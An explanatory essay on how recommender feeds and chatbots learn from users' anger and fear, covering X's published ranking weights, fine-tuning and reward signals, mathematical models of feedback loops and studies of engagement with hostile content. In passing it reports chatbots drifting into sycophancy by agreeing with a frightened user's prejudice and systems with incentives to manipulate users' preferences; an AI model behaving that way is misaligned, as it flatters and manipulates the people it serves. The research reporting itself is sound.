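# How deployed AI systems learn from users' hate and fear: feedback loops in feeds and chatbots

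## How users' anger and fear become training data

Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or products each user of a website or app sees. Chatbots write replies to what people type. Companies adjust both with data from their users, and some of that data comes from people who are angry or afraid at the time. In a feedback loop, a system's output shapes users' behaviour, which then shapes the system's later output. This would occur if a system responded to users' anger or fear by supplying more of what provoked it, and the new material provoked more of the same reactions.

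Large-scale recommendation began in shopping. Amazon deployed the first widely known system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. In 2010, engineers still set the weights in Facebook's formula by hand, giving photos more weight than text, for example. Facebook later used machine learning to predict what each user would respond to. Twitter, now X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Nearly all these systems predict engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The companies care more about revenue and whether people keep coming back, but they have no good way to measure how much a single post adds to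 either, whereas they can measure engagement with every post immediately.

### One angry reply, step by step

Suppose a woman opens X and sees a press release from a politician she can't stand and doesn't follow. X's software has gathered a few thousand candidate posts for her, some from accounts she follows and others that a model retrieved because they looked promising for her. It has scored them, kept the top 50 and shown her 35. These numbers come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the code that X published in August 2026.

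When a user writes a furious reply on X, the platform logs it. The model that ranks the user's feed predicts about sixty actions the user might take on a post. The actions JOPR lists include liking, replying, reposting, copying the link, muting and reporting, but it doesn't list angry replies separately.

The logged reply then has two effects. Her recent actions are part of the model's input, so the predictions for her can change as soon as X scores a new batch of posts, while the model itself stays the same. The reply also becomes data for retraining the model, which is slower. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) describe the standard method in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*: engineers give the model past cases from the logs, the model predicts how the user engaged, and the difference between the prediction and what the user did is used to correct the model. Her reply is now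 one of those cases. It also affects predictions for people she has never met because, as Narayanan explains, most such models estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts.

On her next visit, posts like the press release rank higher in her feed, so she sees more of them and has more occasions to get angry. She can mostly react only to what the feed shows her, so what the system learns about her this week depends on what it learned last week. Knott and colleagues compare this to a car whose steering is very slightly misaligned. The error at any moment is tiny, but the car still leaves the road. To counter this, designers add exploration, which means showing some items the model has no strong prediction about to learn how users respond. X's code, for instance, can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. Exploration weakens the loop but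 doesn't remove it, because much of the feed still depends on records of earlier behaviour.

### The scoring rule

The ranking step has a general form that the big platforms share. For a user *u* and a post *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

Here *a* stands for each possible action, P is the model's predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and *w* is a weight the company chooses. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Facebook used a formula of the same form and at one time gave a reshare or a comment a much larger weight than a like.

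X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have taken it, so the Russian headline, which means that copying a link is worth forty likes, is wrong. Copied links have a larger weight partly because people copy links much less often than they like posts, and a rare action needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect.

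As an invented example, suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the woman will like a friend's holiday post and a 0.5% chance that she will reply to it. Ignoring other actions, the post scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. For the politician's next press release, the model predicts a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.005 + 0.15 = 0.155. X cuts that score by a quarter, to about 0.116, because she does not follow the politician. The press release still ranks well above the friend's post in her feed, even though she is ten times less likely to like it.

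Negative actions can reverse the order. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code, the user Mick gives the August weight for pressing "not interested" as −43.2. If her predicted chance of pressing it were even 0.2%, the press release's score would fall to about 0.051, below the holiday post's. So the rule favours infuriating posts when people who dislike them reply without pressing "not interested". The weights also change, and by early December, according to Mick, they were 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

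### Why a reply is not a vote

People reply to congratulate, to correct and to quarrel, and the formula adds every reply to the score. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that we engage with content "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it".

Bernstein is the senior author of *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure the difference. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and surveyed their values on a standard psychological scale of 19 values. With a browser extension, they collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selects, then scored the values those posts expressed.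 The followed accounts mostly matched their followers' values, and so did much of what people engaged with, chiefly by liking it. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions and often went to posts that clashed with the user's values. Yet the posts that X amplified, meaning the kinds it showed more than a stated baseline would, resembled the replied-to posts more than the liked ones. The researchers call this "the smoking gun" in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*.

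The claim that X learned from users' replies is a little strong. The researchers observed feeds without changing anyone's replies to see what followed, so the claim is an inference from a pattern, though a plausible one. A clash of values is also not the same as anger. But Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has since said much the same. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier said that X had cut ragebait (posts made to provoke anger) about tenfold by giving predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", but he gave no data. By JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, which only quadruples it, and does so only for original posts between people who follow each other.

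*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults, when asked, clearly separated content that draws engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should put first. Researchers call the second judgement a stated preference. Platforms mostly don't use stated preferences because data on behaviour is much more plentiful. Narayanan quotes YouTube engineers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

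Viewing time matters particularly for fear, because a frightened person may read a report of a kidnapping twice and send the link to her sister without ever replying. Both actions raise a post's score on X, where each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004 in August. Taken at face value, twenty seconds would add 0.08, more than the whole score of the holiday post, although JOPR warns that the model's internal scaling may change the real contribution. Narayanan objects that such signals capture automatic, emotional reactions and miss what people would choose on reflection.

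### The people who write the posts

Creators watch how their posts perform and adjust to it. A former social media producer, describing practice at Fox News, said that staff deliberately published posts that would divide people and "elicit a lot of comments". Narayanan, who repeats the remark, also cites research that found American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention. This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it, because the ranking gives more readers to people who post in a certain style, and others copy them.

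Creators therefore add a second feedback loop. The woman's reply changes which existing posts X selects for her, and thousands of replies like hers change what creators post. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a note from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populist and right-wing accounts win a disproportionate share of interactions through insults and emotional content, and that a model trained on interactions will learn to favour those accounts even if no line of code does so explicitly. X has apparently begun to discourage posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, it now labels them, and the replies the model predicts for a labelled post may add nothing to its score, though the public code does not show whether this scoring rule is turned on.

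### One message, three routes into a chatbot

Chatbots respond to users directly, with no creators in between. A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those predictions. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the foreign family next door frightens him and that people like them are all dangerous, and the chatbot agrees that he is at risk. This exchange can influence later output in three ways.

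The company may use the conversation for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like the text in that set, so the developer's choice of text matters a good deal. Developers commonly train only on the chatbot's replies and treat the user's messages as the prompt. In that case, the model isn't trained to imitate the man's own sentences, but it is trained on the chatbot's agreement with him as an example of how to answer a frightened man. If the developer trains on both sides, the model also learns to imitate his hostility. A filter that drops such conversations prevents both outcomes.

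A company may also train its chatbot on how a frightened user responds to its answers. When he presses thumbs-up or comes back the next evening, software converts this into a reward signal, a number that rates a model's output during training. Developers often train a second model to predict these numbers, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. If frightened users reward agreement, the chatbot drifts towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. A thumbs-up is better evidence of approval than a reply on X, because the button roughly means approval, but it records how the user felt at that moment. A return visit is as ambiguous as an angry reply, since the answer may have calmed him or kept him awake.

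The last route, in-context adaptation, changes the model's output without training the model. His message stays in the context, the text the model processes each time it produces an answer, so the next answer continues a conversation in which the neighbours are already described as a threat. Memory features extend this effect across days by saving a note that the user feels unsafe at home and inserting it into later conversations.

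Fine-tuning and reward signals change the model's parameters, so they affect everyone who uses the next version. Context and memory affect only this one man, immediately and without changing the parameters, and their effects stop when he opens a new conversation and deletes the note. A transcript of a chatbot turning nasty over an hour is therefore evidence about context, not about whether the model has learned from anyone's hatred in training. If the company later trains on that conversation, it can change the parameters too.

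### Whose hostility, and which emotion

Unlike the woman and the man, coordinated attackers intend to change how a system behaves towards other people. They agree to flood it with slurs, ratings or reports. A successful attack proves that users can change a system's behaviour, but it is poor evidence about the effects of ordinary anger, which nobody organises and which arrives mixed with far more likes. How much an attack can do depends on the system's design. X's published formula, for example, accounts for reports only through the predicted chance that a given viewer will report a post, so it doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each report the post receives. JOPR adds that a wave of reports could still have an effect through training or moderation.

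Studies also tend to group several different things under "negative" or "toxic" content. Hate is a lasting hostility to a person or group. Researchers often measure something milder, out-group hostility, which is expressed dislike of a group the speaker doesn't belong to, often a political party. Anger is a response to a perceived wrong and often pushes people to answer back. Fear is a response to a threat and may lead people to watch, check and warn others. Negativity is only an unfavourable tone, and includes obituaries and bad restaurant reviews. Knott and colleagues distinguish the pull of moral outrage and negative emotion from the pull of content about political out-groups. A writer and a reader can also feel different things about the same post, so it matters whose emotion a study measures. Software that scores the wording of posts will miss a reader's anger at a calm press release,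 and will misread the delight that a furious post gives its author's allies.

### What a full demonstration needs

We can say that a deployed system has learned from its users' hate or fear in a self-reinforcing way only if four links hold.

1. Users react more to hateful, enraging or frightening content than to comparable content without those qualities.
2. The system learns from the reaction, by retraining or by a change in its stored picture of the user.
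3. The output shifts as a result, and would not have shifted otherwise.
4. The shift grows over time, as the new output produces further reactions.

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divided the loop differently, into what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. They found some evidence for each connection, but the effects were often small and depended on the setting. They complained that every study measured something different, so nobody could combine the results. For example, a finding that outrage gets more replies on one platform can't be combined with a finding that automated accounts on another receive more partisan videos. They also counted a change in users' opinions as part of the loop. A feed can fill up with infuriating posts without changing the reader's opinions,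 which would satisfy the four links above and might still be bad for the reader.

How the system learns is the hardest part of the feedback loop for outsiders to observe. X is the only major social network to publish parts of its ranking code, and researchers told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the release does not give them what they would need. Narayanan explained why in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, after Twitter's first release in 2023. The weights are informative, but the algorithm's behaviour depends on models trained on private data, and the effect on anyone's reach depends on how those models and their users interact. To get around this, Stray and colleagues propose installing a browser extension that engages with extreme content in the background, in addition to the user's own activity,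 and recording how the recommendations change.

Growth in anger over time takes the longest observation to establish, and it may not happen. A diversity rule can limit how uniform a feed becomes, and users have limited time and also hear from friends and family. Any of these can make the loop level off with the feed somewhat angrier than when it started. Comparing a feed on only two dates doesn't show whether its anger has levelled off or is still rising.

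## Mathematical models: when the loop runs away and when it settles

In a simple mathematical model of a feed, hostility can level off or keep rising, depending on the assumptions about users and about where the next batch of posts comes from.

### A toy model

Suppose hostile posts make up a share *s* of a feed, and each draws *r* times as much engagement as a calm post. After every retraining, the platform fills the new feed in proportion to the engagement that each kind of post drew in the old one. The hostile posts drew *rs* and the calm ones 1 − *s*, so the new share is:

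*s*′ = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

If 10% of a feed's posts are hostile and *r* is 1.2, a 20% advantage, one retraining raises the hostile share to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.90), or 11.8%, a change hardly anyone would notice. But the ratio of hostile to calm posts, initially 1 to 9, grows by 20% with each retraining, so the hostile share reaches about 41% after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. With any *r* above 1, the share eventually approaches 100%. If *r* is below 1, perhaps because enough users press "not interested", hostile posts gradually disappear.

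Now suppose that 30% of each new feed comes from a fixed mix with 10% hostile posts, whatever users did last time. The mix could stand for exploration, or for friends' posts in order of time. The rule becomes:

*s*′ = 0.7 × *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*) + 0.3 × 0.1

With the same *r* of 1.2, the share now settles near 16%. At that level the fixed mix dilutes the hostility in each round by as much as the learned part adds. All the feeds in this table start with 10% hostile posts:

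| Engagement advantage | Part of feed from the fixed mix | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | none | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| *r* = 1.2 | none | 41% | 81% | 100% |
| *r* = 1.2 | 30% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| *r* = 2 | 30% | 48% | 49% | 49% |

As the last row shows, a loop can settle and still leave half the feed hostile. Cutting hostile posts to 1% of the mix would not help much in that case, because the feed would still settle at about 41% hostile. The tipping point is an *r* of about 1.43, where 0.7 × *r* equals 1. Above it, even a few hostile posts multiply faster than the mix dilutes them.

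The toy model assumes every link in the loop, and only the growth over time follows from the arithmetic. It leaves out that real users may tire of hostile posts or leave, which would lower *r* as the feed fills up, and that somebody has to write all the extra hostile posts. Its users are all alike and never change their minds. In the model, space is divided in proportion to engagement, whereas platforms sort posts by score. A round has no fixed length, so twenty rounds could mean three weeks or several years.

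### Why retraining can settle

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a bank that thinks an applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They studied what happens when a company trains a model, deploys it, collects the resulting data and trains again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has generated produces the same model. The toy feed that stays at 16% is a rough equivalent.

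Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the training error has a suitably regular shape. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title as their paper, gives the threshold as ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the data shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount, γ measures how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the error's slope can change. If a condition fails, retraining may never settle.

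*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the theorem therefore covers only weak feedback. It also describes a looser guarantee by Farina and Perdomo for feedback of any strength. Under a suitable learning method, a company that picked at random among all the models it had deployed would be close to stable on average, even if no single model was.

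A newer result shows what can hold a strong loop in place. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes the time people spend watching a video as an example. Viewing depends partly on something the model cannot affect, such as the video's quality, which Hardt calls the stable signal *f*\*. It also depends on the model's own last prediction *f*, because the platform gives a more prominent place to videos that it expects people to watch. Retraining then follows the rule:

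new *f* = (α*f*\* + β*f*) / (1 + δ)

α is the strength of the stable signal, and β is now the strength of the feedback. δ is a penalty on large predictions that the engineers choose. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, each round multiplies the previous prediction by 1.5 and adds to it, so predictions grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 cuts the multiplier to 0.75. The predictions then settle at 2α*f*\*, which ranks the videos by quality. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty achieves this however strong the feedback is, provided that the stable signal is not zero. The fixed mix in the toy model has a similar effect, since it too supplies data that don't depend on the last model. Hardt extends the argument to language models that developers train repeatedly on a mixture of human text and the models' own output.

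Retraining can settle and still favor hostile content. The stable signal is whatever draws people regardless of the ranking, and that may include quarrels. The feedback can also differ from post to post, in which case Hardt's formula for the resting point, with no penalty, is the stable signal divided by 1 − β. If two equally good posts each have a stable signal of 1, but β is 0.2 for the calm one and 0.6 for the hostile one, the calm post settles at a score of 1.25 and the hostile one at 2.5. Retraining has then converged, so the hostile post stays ranked above the calm one.

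### Who does the engaging

In the toy model, every reader finds hostile posts more engaging. A lopsided feed can also come from a minority who like and share more than everyone else. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η, a weight the platform chooses. Most readers prefer items from their own side, and they click more on items near the top. They like or share an item only if it is close to their own view.

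The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In the simplest version of the formula, somebody exactly in the middle never does either. Somebody one standard deviation from the middle has a 39% chance of being a person who likes and shares, and at two standard deviations the chance is 86%. After many visits, clicks on items with position *y* are roughly proportional to:

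(1 + η × μ(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

Here *f*(*y*) is how common such items are, and μ(*y*) is how many likes and shares they would attract without any ranking. When η is zero, clicks follow supply, which is greatest in the middle. As η grows, clicks depend more on μ, which peaks on either side of the middle. In the researchers' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased their index of polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. The derivation relies on the approximation that an item's expected rank improves linearly with its popularity, which they supported only with simulations.

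The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to share. Most readers are near the middle, so most likes then go to moderate items, and a larger η reduces polarization while still raising engagement. Germano and colleagues think that this case describes sport and entertainment, and that the lopsided one describes politics.

They looked for the effect in surveys taken around January 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and other interactions. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. After the change, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the moderate centre. The average before the change was 36%. Their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, rose by about 0.12 of a standard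 deviation. (The paper's text gives 0.9, but the figures in its table give 0.12.) In the United States, Facebook users became about 7 percentage points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. The earlier average was 19%.

These surveys fit the model but don't show that the ranking was the cause. The Italian survey asked about the internet in general, and anything else that changed online that winter could have had the same effect. Italy also held an election in March 2018, although leaving out the months before it if anything made the estimates larger. Facebook's update also favoured friends over strangers, so it changed more than η. Short field experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no comparable change in attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that three months may be too short, and that altering the feeds of a few users can't reproduce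 a change made for everyone.

Germano and Gómez then joined a team that tested the mechanism on people. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news items on topics such as vaccination and immigration. Moving an item up one place increased its clicks by about 9%. After clicking, about half of the participants with strongly left or right views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of the rest, which is the pattern Germano and colleagues had assumed.

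They next tested the loop on 1,534 people, with each person's choices changing the list that later participants saw. The neutral rule gave everyone the same list and counted only clicks. The other rule gave left, centre and right separate lists, and counted a click followed by a like or share 101 times as much as a click alone. On the right's lists, strongly right-wing news rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist news fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme news from their own side. In the matching simulations, the averages levelled off after 200 to 300 visits, so this loop settles.

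The live test is the best evidence among these models that such a loop works on people, though it concerns ideological position rather than hostility, and a strongly right-wing article can be polite. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for likes together. Only the simulations separate their effects, and in them personalization mattered more. The experiment had only three independent lists for each topic and rule, and participants had to click on something, unlike people scrolling at home.

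### Negative posts on a simulated Twitter

*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) comes closer to modelling hostility. It simulates French political Twitter with users whose opinions and habits were estimated from real accounts in autumn 2021. The researchers used software to classify 190,000 tweets by 500 users as negative or not, then estimated how much each kind of user wrote and favoured negative messages. A simulated user with a negativity bias of 2 is twice as likely to stop and read a negative message as one that isn't negative. The user may then share the message, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially as the author's opinion gets further from the user's own.

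The simulated platform then learned to predict what each user would share and put those messages first. One version learned only from the tone of messages and of the user's past shares, another only from popularity, and a third from both. On average, all three showed users more negative content than the accounts they followed had posted, while a reverse-chronological feed did not. The tone-only version had the largest effect, showing 26% more negative content than the chronological feed.

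The 26% figure is probably too high for a real platform, because platforms are unlikely to rank by tone alone and the combined version best matched the real pattern of frequent retweeting. The researchers also report that some users saw an excess of more than 300%, but this is little evidence about the effect of algorithms, because their chart shows 3.1% of users seeing more than 3.5 times the negativity of their surroundings in the chronological feed, compared with 2.6% in the tone-only feed. Negative tweets also include sober criticism, not only abuse.

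Unlike the toy model's result, the excess appeared in full as soon as users had any negativity bias, and its size hardly depended on how strong the bias was. A likely reason is that this platform sorts posts. If negative posts are even 1% more likely to be shared, a ranker that has learned this can place all of them above otherwise identical calm posts. In the toy model, a small advantage gives negative posts only a little more space each round. Small measured differences in engagement could therefore matter more on a real platform than in the toy model, at least where posts are otherwise closely matched.

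### When opinions move as well

The simulated platforms described so far mostly learn from tastes that users already have. But seeing something repeatedly may also change how much a person wants it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave this idea an early mathematical form at DeepMind. In their simplest case, a user's interest μ in an item changes each time the system shows it:

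new μ = (1 + *k*)μ + *b*

If *k* is positive, interest almost always grows exponentially, towards obsession or loathing. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. Jiang and colleagues call the runaway case degenerate. They proved that it also occurs when interest fluctuates randomly, as long as strong interest always has some chance of getting stronger and strong dislike always has some chance of deepening.

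They then simulated a user who saw 5 of 100 items at a time, for 5,000 steps. A click usually strengthened the user's interest in an item, and being ignored weakened it. Every system that chose items by expected interest soon narrowed its choice to about five items. A system that chose at random also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. So the extremes came from the assumed psychology, and the recommender affected how quickly the user reached them. The best remedies were constant exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, because then no item has to appear over and over. But adding a little random noise to a perfect predictor could make the problem worse, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest.

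Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, added many users, likes, viewing time and posts that go viral. Their 500 simulated users hold opinions between −1 and 1 on a single question. Users with strong opinions watch videos they agree with for longer. Watching a video pulls a user's opinion towards the video's position, but all users stay partly attached to the opinion they started with. The system bases its recommendations on what a user has liked and watched before and on what is popular with everyone.

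The outcome depended heavily on how many positions the videos could take. With only the two extremes, users split into opposing camps and engagement was at its highest. When one neutral option was added, the neutral videos went viral, opinions gathered around them, and polarization fell below its starting level. With eleven or more positions, most users found something close to their own view and opinions barely moved. This may explain why an earlier model that offered only two extreme articles produced radicalization, while another that offered every position left opinions unchanged.

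Davidson and Ye also found that a population that began mostly neutral polarized more easily than one already split. When the system heavily favoured each user's past likes, the study's measure of extreme opinions rose by 69% in the initially neutral population. Polarization fell when the system put more weight on general popularity than on personal history. I would not rely on that as advice for platforms, because the model's design partly explains why neutral videos do well. The system adds up likes from everyone, so a video that mildly pleases all sides ranks above one that thrills a single side. The model also leaves out posts that go viral because both sides are furious about them, which can happen on a real platform.

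### The incentive to change users

A system that learns what angers people may do harm even if it gains nothing from making them angrier, but some training goals do reward making them angrier. The biased coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows why. To use their formula with invented numbers, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time when a model predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at a prediction of 64.3%, which is then the coin's true chance of landing heads.

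Yet a different prediction gives a smaller error. If the model predicts 75%, the true chance of heads rises to 67.5%. The model is now wrong about the odds, but its average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining never finds this solution because it treats the latest data as given. A method that accounted for the model's influence on the coin would find it. If the model were predicting whether a reader would reply angrily, this second method would have a smaller error when she lost her temper more reliably.

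Jiang and colleagues built an equivalent system for clicks, the "Optimal Oracle". It ignores what the user likes today and picks the items whose appeal grows fastest with each click. It collects the most clicks in the long run, and it drove users' interests to extremes faster than any other system they tried.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed that the way learners are selected can introduce such an incentive. A learner trained only on immediate results may ignore its effect on users. But if an outer process compares several learners over time and keeps the best performers, it can favour those that happen to change users in ways that improve the learners' results. A company that tests versions of its feed for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement is running something like this outer process by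 hand, even if each version predicts only the next click.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies systems trained explicitly for long-term engagement. This training rewards a system for making users' preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers proposed learning from past data how preferences respond to recommendations, predicting the shift a new system would cause, and penalizing the system if that shift strays too far from one judged safe, such as how people would have changed without the system. In their simulations, this avoided manipulation while still producing engagement. It is still hard to decide which changes in a person count as safe, and no formula can settle that question.

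The incentive does not specifically favor hate or fear. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024), a recommender that can observe everyone's opinions shows all users the same item and maximizes engagement indefinitely. Engagement falls as users' opinions get further from the item's position, so it would be highest if everyone agreed with the item. The recommender gains from making users angry only if angry users are easier to predict or engage more.

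A platform can also raise engagement and leave users worse off without changing what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people who make choices in the moment that they would not make on reflection. The platform in the model wants to make its users happy but sees only their behaviour. Users may then have long sessions that they get very little out of. A change in content that raises engagement can make users more or less happy, depending on the change. A series of changes can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit, so the platform's numbers would look excellent until then. The toy model can't produce this sudden exit because its *r* is constant.

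### Taking the ranking away

When *r* is 1 in the toy model, the hostile share stays at 10%. The other models' results also depend on how users behave. In Germano and colleagues' model, extreme users must share more, and in Chavalarias and colleagues' model, readers must be drawn to negative posts. The models show what follows from these habits, but not that people have them, except where the researchers estimated the habits from data. The same habits might cause much of the harm even without a ranking algorithm.

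Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this with 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model with a profile based on an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. They formed partisan clusters, and a small group gained most of the followers. More partisan users had slightly more influence (the correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11), though this effect nearly disappeared in one of the five runs.

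Half of each user's feed consisted of widely reposted posts by strangers, so the researchers' claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. The version that replaced those posts with the newest ones is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the partisan clusters remained, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg speculate that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed. Of the six changes they tried, only favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning substantially weakened the link.

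In the chronological version, no software learns from anyone's reactions. Users take over the algorithm's role by reposting what stirs them. Their followers discover the author, and some of those followers start following that author too. Chavalarias and colleagues found something similar. Their chronological feed had no excess of negative posts, but highly negative authors were still over-represented among the most popular 1%, because readers stopped at their messages more often and passed them on.

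How far to trust language models as stand-ins for people is an open question. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns with two other models, though different language models may share biases about how partisans behave. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, compared a simulation of 13,835 language-model users with a study of real people. When the researchers added verified news to feeds, engagement with news moved in the same direction in both. That is encouraging for simulations of news reading, but the comparison didn't test whether a language model playing an angry partisan reposts what a real one would.

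## Behavioural studies: whether people respond more to hostile and fearful content

In the toy model, hostile posts take over a feed only if they draw more engagement than calm ones (*r* > 1). Researchers who measure clicks, shares and time spent usually find this advantage for hostile content, but its size varies greatly depending on which of these they measure. Their results for fearful content are inconsistent.

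### Clicks on headlines

The largest experiments come from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site tested the most promising by showing them to visitors at random and counting the clicks, and it later gave researchers the records of more than 32,000 tests. Each test compares headlines for the same story, so a headline can't win because its story is more dramatic.

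Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data. They counted positive and negative words using a standard sentiment dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so each negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

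With an *r* of 1.023 and no fixed mix, the hostile share of the toy feed would rise from 10% to only about 15% in twenty rounds. Sorting posts by score could magnify hostile posts' small advantage, as in the simulation of French Twitter.

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) separately analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. They also found that negative words helped, but positive words had no significant effect. Their model, which used emotional words, pronouns, length and readability, picked the winning headline in a pair 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so features like these explain little of a headline's success.

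Matias (2024), who helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that in about 22% of the tests Upworthy had probably not assigned headlines to individual visitors at random. The likely cause was a cache that kept serving everyone the same headline until it expired. Both research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

Robertson and colleagues also counted words for separate emotions. They had expected anger, fear and sadness all to attract clicks, but only sadness did. When the proportion of sad words rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a click rose by 0.7%. The same increase in fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%. Anger had no detectable effect, though the test could not rule out a small one. In an exploratory analysis of mixed emotions, headlines that scored high for outrage or disapproval got more clicks.

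The dictionary scores words rather than readers' feelings. Upworthy also marketed itself as a source of positive news, and many of its stories were about children, school and family life. Readers who avoid the word "afraid" in that setting might still open a report of a stabbing in their own street. So the result doesn't show that people generally avoid frightening news, but it is a good reason not to treat fear as a milder kind of anger.

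### Shares and the other side

Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier research had mostly linked fear and anger to sharing, which is public, whereas clicking is private. People may share different kinds of stories from the ones they open, because sharing shows their friends which side they are on.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as its politicians' names and labels like "leftist" or "right-wing". Each of these words was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for each negative word and no reliable difference for words about one's own side. The increase for words about the other side ranged from 29% for conservative news outlets to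 180% for Republican members of Congress, both on Twitter. On Facebook, each of these words was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

An *r* of 1.67 would be large enough for the hostile share of the toy feed to settle at about 40%, even with 30% of the feed coming from the fixed mix. But the 67% figure is for mentions of opponents, which need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts in the liberal data, with 82,886 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached. A popular Republican tweet named two leading Democrats, but it opened by asking people to retweet it, which may have increased its retweets.

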